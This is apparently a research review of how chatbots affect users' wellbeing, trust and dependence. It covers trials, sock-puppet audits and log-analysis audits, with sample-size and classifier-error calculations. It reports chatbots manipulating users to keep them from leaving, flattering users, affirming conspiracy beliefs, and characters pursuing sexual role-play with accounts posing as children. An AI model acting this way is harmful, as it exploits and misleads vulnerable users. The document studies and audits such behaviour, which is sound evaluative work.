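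The evidence that participants came to want the chatbot more is weaker than the evidence that they came to like it less. The rise in sadness came mostly from the final week, when they were about to lose access permanently, and people can be sad when something ends without being dependent on it. The trial also paid participants to attend fixed sessions, so they couldn't show that they wanted the chatbot more by using it more often.

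The only behavioural test let people choose at the end between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. 44% said goodbye, even though it took extra time for no extra pay. On average, friendly versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but the team hadn't randomly assigned people to the month-long and single-session trials.

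Kirk and colleagues also found that in 23% of individuals, liking fell over time while sadness rose, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, an increase of about four percentage points. When the friendly version discussed emotional topics and the cold one discussed policy, they estimate one extra case for every 11 people. People who showed this pattern were not necessarily clinically dependent, because the main classification counts any fall in liking combined with any rise in sadness, however small.

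### Moderate friendliness had the largest effect

Liking and attachment both peaked at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the chatbot less and felt less attached to it, perhaps because they found so much emotion from a machine unsettling. Because the study tested only five settings, the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

The team also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model scored about the same as the steered model at λ = 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the level at which liking and attachment both peak. A company that kept whichever version users found most engaging could therefore end up with the one they became most attached to.

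### Health, reliance and trust

After a month of use, friendly chatbots had done no more for people's emotional or social health, on average, than cold ones. The difference in emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out anything but a small average effect, though a few people could still have been helped or harmed. Friendly versions lifted people's mood slightly more right after a chat, but this benefit faded over the month.

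People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional chats may not have done harm, because the emotional group ended with about the same emotional health as people who had only one session, while the policy group ended with better. That comparison wasn't randomised either.

None of the published measures covers trust directly. Friendliness slightly increased people's reliance on the chatbot, a measure that combines wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions and having used its information or advice. Friendliness didn't affect how helpful the chatbot seemed, which is the closest measure to perceived competence.

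The topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's friendliness. In the first week, people who discussed emotional matters scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and by the fourth week the gap was 10.1 points. The researchers did not assess the quality of the advice, so it is unclear whether the extra reliance was warranted. They also ran tasks in which the chatbot tried to influence people's moral views and charitable donations. These tasks should provide more evidence about behaviour, but the researchers left the results for a separate paper.

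### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged over 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

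An early version of the paper attributed some better outcomes to the engaging voice. The revised abstract reports that no assigned condition had a significant effect, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes regardless of condition.

Fang and colleagues randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so their results don't establish that heavy use harmed participants. Suppose 100 equally lonely people each chat for five minutes a day. In the second week, 20 of them go through a break-up, which raises their loneliness by half a point on a four-point scale and leads them to chat for 15 minutes a day. By the end, the heavy users are half a point lonelier than the rest, even though the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The researchers adjusted for people's starting scores, but that wouldn't help in this example because everyone started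 with the same score.

A trial that randomly assigned people to, say, five or thirty minutes a day would test the effect of usage time much better. Participants in this trial averaged about five minutes a day, so its results are weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI's large-scale analysis of real ChatGPT conversations covers heavier users, but it is also observational.

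Unlike Kirk and colleagues, the team measured trust. People who trusted the chatbot more also reported more emotional dependence and more problematic use. But the researchers asked about trust only at the end, so trust may have led to dependence or the other way round.

### Longer studies and possible benefits

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial in 2026 with 1,364 people. Participants either discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot over 12 sessions, or had no chatbot. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, and the increase was steeper for the sycophantic one, even though the chatbots kept no memory of earlier sessions.

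In the steering-vector trial, by contrast, participants' ratings of feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week. It isn't clear why the results differ. Everyone who used a chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial discussed a personal problem, whereas participants in the steering-vector trial had more sessions and half of them debated policy.

By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). They didn't spend less time with others, so the change was apparently in how those interactions felt. Emotional wellbeing did not differ between users of the three chatbots. The effects were no larger among people who had trusted AI advice more beforehand.

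The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still using chatbots intensively, confiding in them or treating them as companions tended to have lower wellbeing. The statistical link was mainly through spending less time with people in person, and the estimated indirect effects were tiny, at 0.02–0.03 standard deviations.

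This study has the same problem with cause and effect. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use and socialising at the same time, and someone whose friends have moved away may well turn to a chatbot. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were also more likely to be among the 63% who dropped out. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the dropout as far as they could.

Some studies find benefits. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who weren't assigned one. It also cites evidence of temporary relief from loneliness over a week. But in another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly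 in person.

These benefits don't necessarily contradict the null results from the larger trials. Kirk and colleagues mainly compared chatbots with other chatbots, so their main comparison would have shown no difference if every version had helped equally. The wellness app study compared students who had the app with people who didn't. Part of the students' improvement could come from expecting the app to help, and an app built for wellness may also work better than a general chatbot made friendlier.

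### What people trusted My AI to do

Large trials usually give everyone the same kind of task, which hides how much trust varies with what a person wants. *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) studied 27 young adults who were asked to use My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, however they liked for four weeks in 2024. They answered open-ended questions after one week, halfway through and at the end.

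Most participants found My AI useful for everyday suggestions, and several acted on them. One said, "I could make a banger carbonara from what it told me". But many wouldn't rely on it for scientific or complex questions because it gave no sources. People who used it as a search tool were often disappointed, while those who saw it as a social chatbot were more forgiving of mistakes. A single trust score would average over these differences.

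Trust also depended on Snapchat itself. Nearly all participants were unsure what the company did with their conversations, and many limited what they shared. Some found it natural to have a chatbot in a familiar app, but one participant complained that it kept sending her adverts. The chatbot's friendliness encouraged people to chat, but some found it fake or uncomfortable and so trusted the chatbot less.

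Over the month, some participants grew more comfortable with My AI and found new uses for it, while others became more critical. None formed a strong bond with it, and several said they would stop using it because of concerns about trust.

This small study covered Swedes and Norwegians aged 20 to 30, whom the researchers recruited through their own networks. The participants had little experience of My AI and used it because the researchers asked them to, so they probably differ from people who seek out a companion. The researchers also asked directly about privacy and risk in the surveys, which may have prompted some of the worries. The study helps explain why trust changes, but it can't show how often trust rises or falls.

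### Does trust grow, fade or turn into habit?

None of these studies tracked trust, reliance and the accuracy of the chatbot's advice together over months. The available evidence suggests that trust falls when users can see a system's mistakes, but that they can keep using it out of routine whether or not their trust grows.

Mistakes are relatively easy to see in programming. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. 17% reported lower trust after their first use, and 37% did after extended use. Increases in trust were more common after the first use. Some of the later falls may have been healthy, if the students had at first expected too much.

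Repeated conversations with a chatbot don't seem to correct people's trust in it when they get no feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which a chatbot argued for an answer in each of several rounds. People who learned whether it had been right adjusted their trust in it, while people without feedback did not adjust theirs significantly. Without feedback, the chatbot changed the minds of unsure participants 89% of the time in the final round. It still persuaded unsure participants 61% of the time after they learned that it had been wrong four times in a row. The experiments found no clear sign that repeated conversation builds trust by itself, but a few rounds can't show what happens over months of use.

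Repeated exposure may change how users see a chatbot that gives personal advice, even though they rarely get clear feedback on that advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. However, every group had five sessions, so the study can't fully separate the effect of using the chatbot from that of answering the same questions each day.

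The best evidence of habit comes from the year-long Character.AI survey. People who had made the chatbot a bigger part of their daily lives at the start were much more likely to still be using it a year later. Using it mainly for companionship, or confiding in it more, didn't predict who would stay. This fits the idea that routine keeps people using an app, though the survey didn't test whether they trusted it.

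Some of these habits may carry over to other chatbots. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of companion apps talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, the users' perceptions of it and of their own companions began to converge. The study included no people without companions, so the researchers can't tell how much of this came from existing habits and how much from getting to know the new chatbot.

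## Sock-puppet audits with simulated users

Trials with volunteers can measure trust, but they take weeks and can't easily show whether a chatbot treats some users differently. Lonely people might get clingier replies because the app responds to signs of loneliness in their profiles, or because they write longer and more emotional messages. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers play the users, so they control what each user says and what the company can see about that user.

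A full audit has six steps:

1. Define the personas, such as a retired teacher who lives alone.
2. Create accounts for each persona.
3. Fix how the accounts behave, using a script or a language model with standing instructions.
4. Vary one attribute, such as the age on the profile, and keep everything else the same.
5. Record what the system shows or writes.
6. Compare the results for the different values of the attribute.

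Many tests of chatbots leave out the personas and accounts, and simply send every model the same prompts.

### Fixed prompts without a history

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 14 models, all now several generations old, 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour. Each model received each prompt once, and three language models judged the replies. Such behaviour appeared in an average of 48% of conversations. In the "user retention" category the average was 77%, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

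Every model got the same prompts, so the benchmark can be used to compare models, but it can't measure how often people encounter this behaviour, since ordinary users don't write messages to provoke it. The benchmark defines "user retention" narrowly, as fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. A model could avoid this and still press users to stay when they say goodbye. Kran and colleagues also couldn't systematically test the hidden instructions that companies add to their products, so a companion app built on one of these models might behave quite differently.

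A better fixed-prompt test varies one thing about the prompt. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far a model's support for a claim follows the user's apparent belief in it. Language models wrote 32 prompts about each of 349 claims, some sceptical and some credulous. The same models then estimated two probabilities for each exchange: v, how likely the user seems to think the claim is, and c, how likely the reply makes it sound. For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

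logit(c) = α + β · logit(v), with logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The score is the average β multiplied by 100, so 0 means the user's belief makes no difference. Suppose a model with a score of 28 presents a claim to a neutral user as 50% likely. It would present the same claim as about 60% likely to someone who is 80% sure it is true, and about 40% likely to someone who is 80% sure it is false.

When users asked about a claim, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1. Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a sign with an exaggerated health statistic. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 70 and Fable 5 scored 19. A chatbot may therefore dispute a false belief in conversation but write it into a document without comment.

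The rankings are more reliable than the scores. Two models wrote the prompts, and in conversation every chatbot scored 8 to 22 points higher on one model's prompts than on the other's. Botas and colleagues also point out that a model could score well by keeping its position even when given good evidence against it.

Both tests stop after a single reply. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who sends five messages and adapts to the chatbot's answers. Across eight models, 94% of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited came after the first reply. A high share was to be expected, because an even spread over five replies would put 80% of them after the first, and the simulated user was following a plan to apply pressure. Still, a test that ended after one reply would have missed nearly all of these failures.

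FIGS also scores whether the chatbot acknowledges what users say about their feelings and circumstances. Instructing Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy failures from 64% to 7% but raised its acknowledgement failures from 5.5% to 42%, a rise that scoring sycophancy alone would have missed.

Scripting the pushback doesn't fully solve the problem. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) objects that each scripted sycophancy test fixes the number of turns and the wording of the user's challenge, as if these choices didn't affect the result. It cites research in which asking only "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers.

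### The same behaviour with a different profile

Sock-puppet accounts let an auditor test how a system responds to who the user appears to be. In data from real users, this is hard to separate from how the system responds to what they do. Older people, for instance, may see different posts because the platform knows their age or because they click on different things.

Morosini and colleagues define the quantity an audit should estimate as

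Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Here π is the behaviour policy, the rule for how an account responds to what it sees. S is an attribute the platform can see, with values s₀ and s₁, Y is the outcome, and E is the average over many runs. Suppose the same policy runs on accounts with stated ages of 25 and 55, and toxic posts make up 5% of what the younger accounts see and 6% for the older ones. Δ is then one percentage point, and differences in how older and younger people behave can't explain it.

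Accounts that follow the same policy may still act differently. If the "older" accounts see more angry posts, they may like more of them, and the platform may then show them even more. Δ includes this feedback, so it measures the full effect of the attribute over the period, not just its effect on the first recommendation.

### Tests on X and TikTok

The team tested this on X with 1,120 accounts over 24 days, starting on US presidential election day in November 2024. They built 14 personas from census data and a survey-based classification of political views. Each persona had 80 accounts, split equally between an unchanged profile and profiles with a different age, gender or location. The accounts used GPT-4o to process each post and choose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. They divided their sessions between X's algorithmic "For You" feed and its chronological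 "Following" feed, and recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts.

The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in the algorithmic feed, relative to its share of the chronological one.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning accounts | Change, right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
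| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

These are relative changes, so toxic posts rose from 3.9% to about 5.4% of what the accounts saw. The algorithmic feed also includes posts from people the account doesn't follow, so the comparison measures the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone.

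Averaged over all personas, only two of the 18 effects of age, gender and location were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained so after correction for multiple tests. But 26 of the 252 effects on individual personas were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and joint tests found some effect for all six outcomes. The same profile change seems to have shifted the feed in different directions for different personas. With only 20 accounts per persona and condition, the study was too small to show reliably which personas X treated differently, and Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory.

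In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) studied how TikTok's recommendations change over time. They set up 68 accounts, each to simulate an interest in a flat earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics. To establish the interest, an account searched for the topic, then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 matching videos. After waiting a day, it browsed recommended videos for up to an hour a day, usually for 15 days. GPT-4.1 classified which videos matched the account's interest, and the account skipped the rest.

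In one part of the audit, the accounts established an interest only in their polarising topic, but also watched any cooking videos that TikTok recommended. Each topic had eight accounts. The politics accounts saw a total of 5,117 videos on their topic, compared with 735 for flat earth, 126 for vaccines and six for climate change. Cooking videos gradually displaced videos on the topic in the last three groups, but not among the politics accounts. All the accounts liked cooking videos, which encouraged this shift but doesn't explain the difference between topics. Differences in the supply of suitable videos could explain part of it.

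Accounts that watched only one side of US politics kept seeing mostly that side. Four other accounts watched both sides, and TikTok showed them mainly left-leaning videos. The reported p-value for this imbalance, about 2 × 10⁻²², greatly overstates the certainty. If each account counted once for each side, the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.03, so the calculation must have treated repeated observations from the same accounts as independent. Pecher and colleagues add that political events during the audit may have influenced the result.

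The feeds on X and TikTok recommend existing posts, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies. These findings are therefore not direct evidence about chatbots, but auditors can use the same design to test chatbots.

### Child accounts on Character.AI

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes a test in which adults posed as children on Character.AI. The advocacy group, working with the Heat Initiative, created accounts for five personas aged 12 to 15, including a 13-year-old *Star Wars* fan with depression. For each persona, the testers picked ten characters that might appeal to such a child and that had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They stated the child's age within the first five minutes of each conversation. After 15 minutes, they dropped characters that contributed few ideas or questions and talked to the remaining 26 for longer.

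Over about 50 hours, the testers logged 669 harmful interactions. They counted each reply with harmful content once, however many sentences it had. Of these, 296 involved grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 emotional manipulation, 98 violence and self-harm, 58 mental health risks, and 44 racism and hate speech. When testers took breaks, many characters sent messages urging them to return.

The test shows that characters presented as adults pursued romantic or sexual conversations with accounts whose stated age was under 18, despite the platform's filters. Even one clear case would be serious, so this conclusion holds regardless of the exact count. That count depends on a broad definition of grooming, which includes flirting and excessive praise as well as sexual activity.

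The report doesn't give the total number of replies, so the share that were harmful is unknown. It would be 11% if the characters replied every 30 seconds on average, for a total of about 6,000 replies, and 45% if they replied every two minutes. The 296 grooming instances also aren't necessarily separate incidents, since one long role-play could produce dozens.

The test also can't show how the child's age affected the replies, because nobody sent the same messages from adult accounts. The characters may have ignored the stated age, or the filters may have made their replies much milder than those an adult would have received. The results don't represent a typical child's experience either, because the testers chose the characters, dropped the less talkative ones and sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, notes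 that the company has since restricted younger users' access, so the findings may not apply to the current product.

### Varying memory, age and vulnerability

General assistants increasingly remember their users, so memory is an obvious attribute to vary. Several teams have done this by adding memory systems to models. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), GPT-4o mini's sycophancy rate on factual judgements was 47% with one such system, compared with 37% when the model received the full earlier dialogue. The paper suggests that a memory system can make old information about the user stand out more than it would in the whole conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found more sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat history, across five models, and attributes much of the increase to the step that extracts memories from conversations.

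Auditors can easily change more than the attribute they mean to vary. *OP-Bench* (2026) compared replies to the same users with and without memory, and found more deferential language when memory was on. But the prompt for the memory condition also told the model to use the memory to make its reply "personalized and engaging", so that instruction may have caused some of the change.

Tests of age have a similar problem. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) gave each simulated age group a different product. For example, young children talked to a companion called Bobo, and adolescents to an emotional-support character called Sister Lucy. This is realistic, because companies sell different products to different ages, but any difference between the groups could come from the product rather than the user's age. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026)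 compared older and younger groups on the same systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and few of its comparisons showed a clear difference. Some groups on Replika had only nine or ten members, so the study could easily have missed real differences.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested eight companion apps with personas at different stages of a crisis, running 80 trials for each combination of persona and stage. For an elderly widow, the average number of "red flags" in the apps' behaviour rose from 9.1 per trial at the ideation stage to 18.5 at the planning stage. For a young woman, it fell from 9.9 to 6.6. Averaging over personas would hide this contrast, much as averaging hid the mixed effects on X. The personas differ in age, sex and circumstances all at once, so the results can't show which of these matters.

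Testing a model through a programming interface is faster than using real accounts, but the results may not match the product. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends at least a small manual audit of the real chatbot to check that it behaves similarly. Using real accounts is also feasible. For *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT and Replika accounts a fake name, age, country and hobbies, then returned a day later to ask what happens to a user's data after death. They used only six accounts, but auditors could prepare accounts in the same way to test for sycophancy or clinginess.

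### An audit of goodbyes

The earlier audit of companion apps' farewells used a new account or a fresh conversation each time, so it couldn't show whether an app responds differently to users it has information about. A follow-up could test whether a profile that suggests loneliness makes clingy replies more common. It would have three groups of accounts:

- "Lonely" accounts have a saved profile saying that the user lives alone and rarely sees friends.
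- "Sociable" accounts have a profile of the same length saying that the user lives with friends and sees them often.
- "Repeat" accounts are identical to the sociable ones, and show how much the results vary by chance.

Every account sends the same character the same ten messages about planning a meal, followed by a single goodbye, "I'm going to log off now". The auditors run the accounts in random order over the same few days, so that an update to the app affects all three groups about equally.

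Two people who don't know which group a reply came from then judge whether it discourages the user from leaving. They can use the six categories from the earlier audit, but should record harmless questions, such as an offer to save the recipe, separately. They should also score warmth separately, because a reply can be affectionate without being manipulative. The auditors set these rules before they see any replies.

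The number of accounts needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of clingy replies in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. If we assume 30% for sociable accounts, which is close to Replika's rate in the earlier audit, and want to detect a rise to 40% for lonely ones, then

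n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353

The audit therefore needs 353 accounts per group, or 1,059 in total. A general assistant may rarely give clingy replies, and detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take 432 accounts per group. With 20 per group, the audit could reliably detect only very large differences, such as a rise from 30% to about 70%.

Auditors could use fewer accounts by having each one say goodbye five times, but replies to the same account may resemble one another. If 20% of the variation lies between accounts, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8, and each group needs 636 goodbyes from 128 accounts. This works only if the auditors can clear the app's memory between conversations, because otherwise the app will have a record of the user's four earlier goodbyes by the fifth.

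Testing whether the effect of loneliness differs between groups, for example older and younger users, takes many more accounts. Detecting a ten-point difference between the two effects would take about 2,800 accounts, with 700 in each of four groups. Auditors should therefore decide in advance which comparison matters most, instead of testing many small groups and reporting the ones that stand out.

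If accounts with lonely profiles got more clingy replies, the audit would show that the app responds to the profile, but not whether those replies make lonely people stay longer or change how much they trust the app. A puppet logs off when instructed and has no trust to report, so measuring those effects requires experiments with people.

### Realism, updates and detection

A simulated user may be a poor imitation of a person. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) checks each simulated user for contradictions with its persona, leaked answers, failure to respond to the chatbot and odd decisions about when to stop. Morosini and colleagues argue that their puppets don't need to imitate people faithfully, because all accounts with the same persona follow the same policy. A bias that affects every condition equally cancels out in a comparison. But if a chatbot behaves badly only in response to messages the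 puppets never write, the comparison will miss that behaviour.

Conversations can also diverge when a language model plays the user. Two accounts with the same policy may soon be discussing different things because each responds to what the chatbot wrote. The estimate then includes every way the attribute changed the conversation before the goodbye. A fixed script keeps the user's messages identical, but the exchange can become absurd if the chatbot asks a question and the next message ignores it. For the goodbye audit, a script is probably the better start because its results are easier to interpret. Auditors could then check whether those results hold with simulated users who adapt.

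Pulipaka and colleagues found that repeating the same test changed the share of sycophantic conversations by three to five percentage points, so auditors who run each condition only once can mistake noise for an effect. Companies also update their models, sometimes without notice. Testing the groups at the same time keeps auditors from mistaking an update for an effect of loneliness, but the findings can still be out of date by publication.

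Because platforms look for fake accounts, the researchers auditing X added human-like delays between actions, matched each account's IP address to its stated location and spread out the creation of accounts. X still locked some accounts temporarily until they verified an email address. The researchers found no evidence that one condition lost more accounts than another, a difference that would have biased the comparison. TikTok banned none of the accounts used to audit it, but a platform could treat suspicious accounts differently without banning them. Both audits also used new accounts, and an algorithm may rely more on profile information when an account has little history.

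### Terms of service and fraud law

Fake accounts often break a platform's terms of service. The Slovakia-based TikTok researchers say that Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act permits this for research on systemic risks. The article covers the largest online platforms and search engines, so it may not protect someone auditing a small companion app. Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic for their audit of X and cite a 2018 US court decision as allowing researchers to violate terms of service.

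US researchers have worried most about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, and the Justice Department said the next year that it would avoid charging good-faith security research under it. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) argues that laws against wire fraud and identity fraud could still apply, although it says many people now believe that researchers face only civil lawsuits. Such research often involves false names, misleading personal details or a disguised location. It is uncertain when a sock puppet would break these laws, and that uncertainty may be enough to deter a university or a small charity.

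Xiao and colleagues ran into the problem while planning a study of online age checks, which would have required them to submit false information. Chatbot auditors may soon face it too, because New York's new law presumes that users are children. To compare child and adult accounts, auditors will have to get the adult ones through an age check. Using a fake or altered identity document can be a criminal offence, depending on the jurisdiction. Auditors could instead recruit adults to verify accounts with their own documents, but that would make it much harder to run hundreds of accounts.

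## Audits of conversation logs

In log analysis, auditors take a sample of the conversations stored on a company's servers and count how often something happens. They could use these records to estimate how many lonely users a chatbot has and how often those users get clingy replies. A sock-puppet audit can show how the chatbot treats a lonely user, but it can't measure either of these. Auditors can also relate the counts to other records, such as users' ratings or how often users return.

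Auditors can't read a million conversations themselves, and most users haven't agreed to let a stranger read theirs. Auditors therefore have a language model classify each conversation according to written instructions, and they look only at totals and summaries. To check the model's labels, people label a small set of conversations by hand, usually ones that users have agreed to share. The estimated rate is the share of conversations that the model flags.

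### Three ways a chatbot can mislead or replace judgement

Sharma and colleagues, two of them from Anthropic and two from outside it, took 1,499,397 random conversations from one week on Claude.ai in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which has three forms:

- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because the chatbot confirms that a neighbour is spying on them.
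- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user hands over moral judgements, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

The study mostly measures potential because a transcript rarely shows what someone really values. For example, a person who sends a break-up message written by the chatbot may agree with every word.

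A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the severity of each of the three forms in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated whether the user was vulnerable, attached to the chatbot, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. The researchers then had Opus 4.5 summarise the relevant conversations, grouped similar summaries and read descriptions of the groups.

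Severe reality distortion potential occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms of severe distortion potential were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000. Moderate distortion potential was much more common. The team analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, 7,883 for value judgement distortion and 13,172 for action distortion, which implies rates of roughly 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.9%. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

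These averages depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. A companion app running the same model would probably have a much higher overall rate.

Sycophantic agreement was the most common source of reality distortion potential, while outright fabrication was rare. In one group of severe cases, the chatbot treated ordinary events as proof of a conspiracy against the user, replying with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most of these users sought such agreement and built on it.

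Some transcripts also contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and most of them showed no regret. In 0.018%, they had taken an action that didn't reflect their values, typically by sending a message that the chatbot had drafted. Some of these users expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message may never return to the chat to say so.

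### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an apparently accurate classifier can be mostly wrong about rare events. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. A hypothetical classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is its false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%. In general,

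share of flags that are correct = p · s / (p · s + (1 − p) · f)

where p is the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. An auditor who simply reported the share of flagged conversations would give a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true one.

If the auditor knows how often the classifier errs, they can correct for it:

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which gives the correct rate of 0.1%. But a small error in the false-positive rate makes the result badly wrong. An auditor who thought the false-positive rate was 0.9% would estimate the true rate at 0.2%, and one who thought it was 1.1% would get a negative number. To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations.

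Screening out irrelevant conversations first makes a much larger share of the classifier's flags correct. Suppose a screening model keeps 90% of the harmful conversations and 7.3% of the others. The classifier then receives 90 harmful conversations and about 7,290 harmless ones, and flags 81 of the harmful ones and 73 of the harmless ones. About 53% of its flags are correct, but the audit misses 19 of the 100 harmful conversations instead of ten. This assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if they come from the same company and process the same text.

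Sharma and colleagues checked Opus against one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus matched 74% of the 350 ratings exactly and was within one level on 96%. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Severe cases were also overrepresented in the 50 conversations, so the check can't show how often Opus raises false alarms in ordinary use.

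Opus rated only 0.076% of all conversations as severe for reality distortion, so false alarms at that level can't exceed 0.076% of conversations. But many of the severe ratings could still be wrong, and the process also misses cases. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the screening model removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential. "Fewer than one in 1,000" is therefore a reasonable description of the severe cases, but 0.076% is more precise than the checks can support. The team warns against treating its figures as high-precision estimates.

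### OpenAI's estimates of rare crises

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares amount to about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with potentially heightened attachment.

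OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It says the estimates may change significantly, but it doesn't give the detection system's sensitivity or false-positive rate. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 (0.05%), most of the 0.07% would be false alarms. The system could also miss people, because signs of risk can be spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversation, as OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere.

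The studies also use different units of measurement. Heightened attachment appeared in 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users but only 0.03% of its messages, while the Claude study counted conversations. Readers therefore can't use these figures to tell whether ChatGPT or Claude has the bigger problem.

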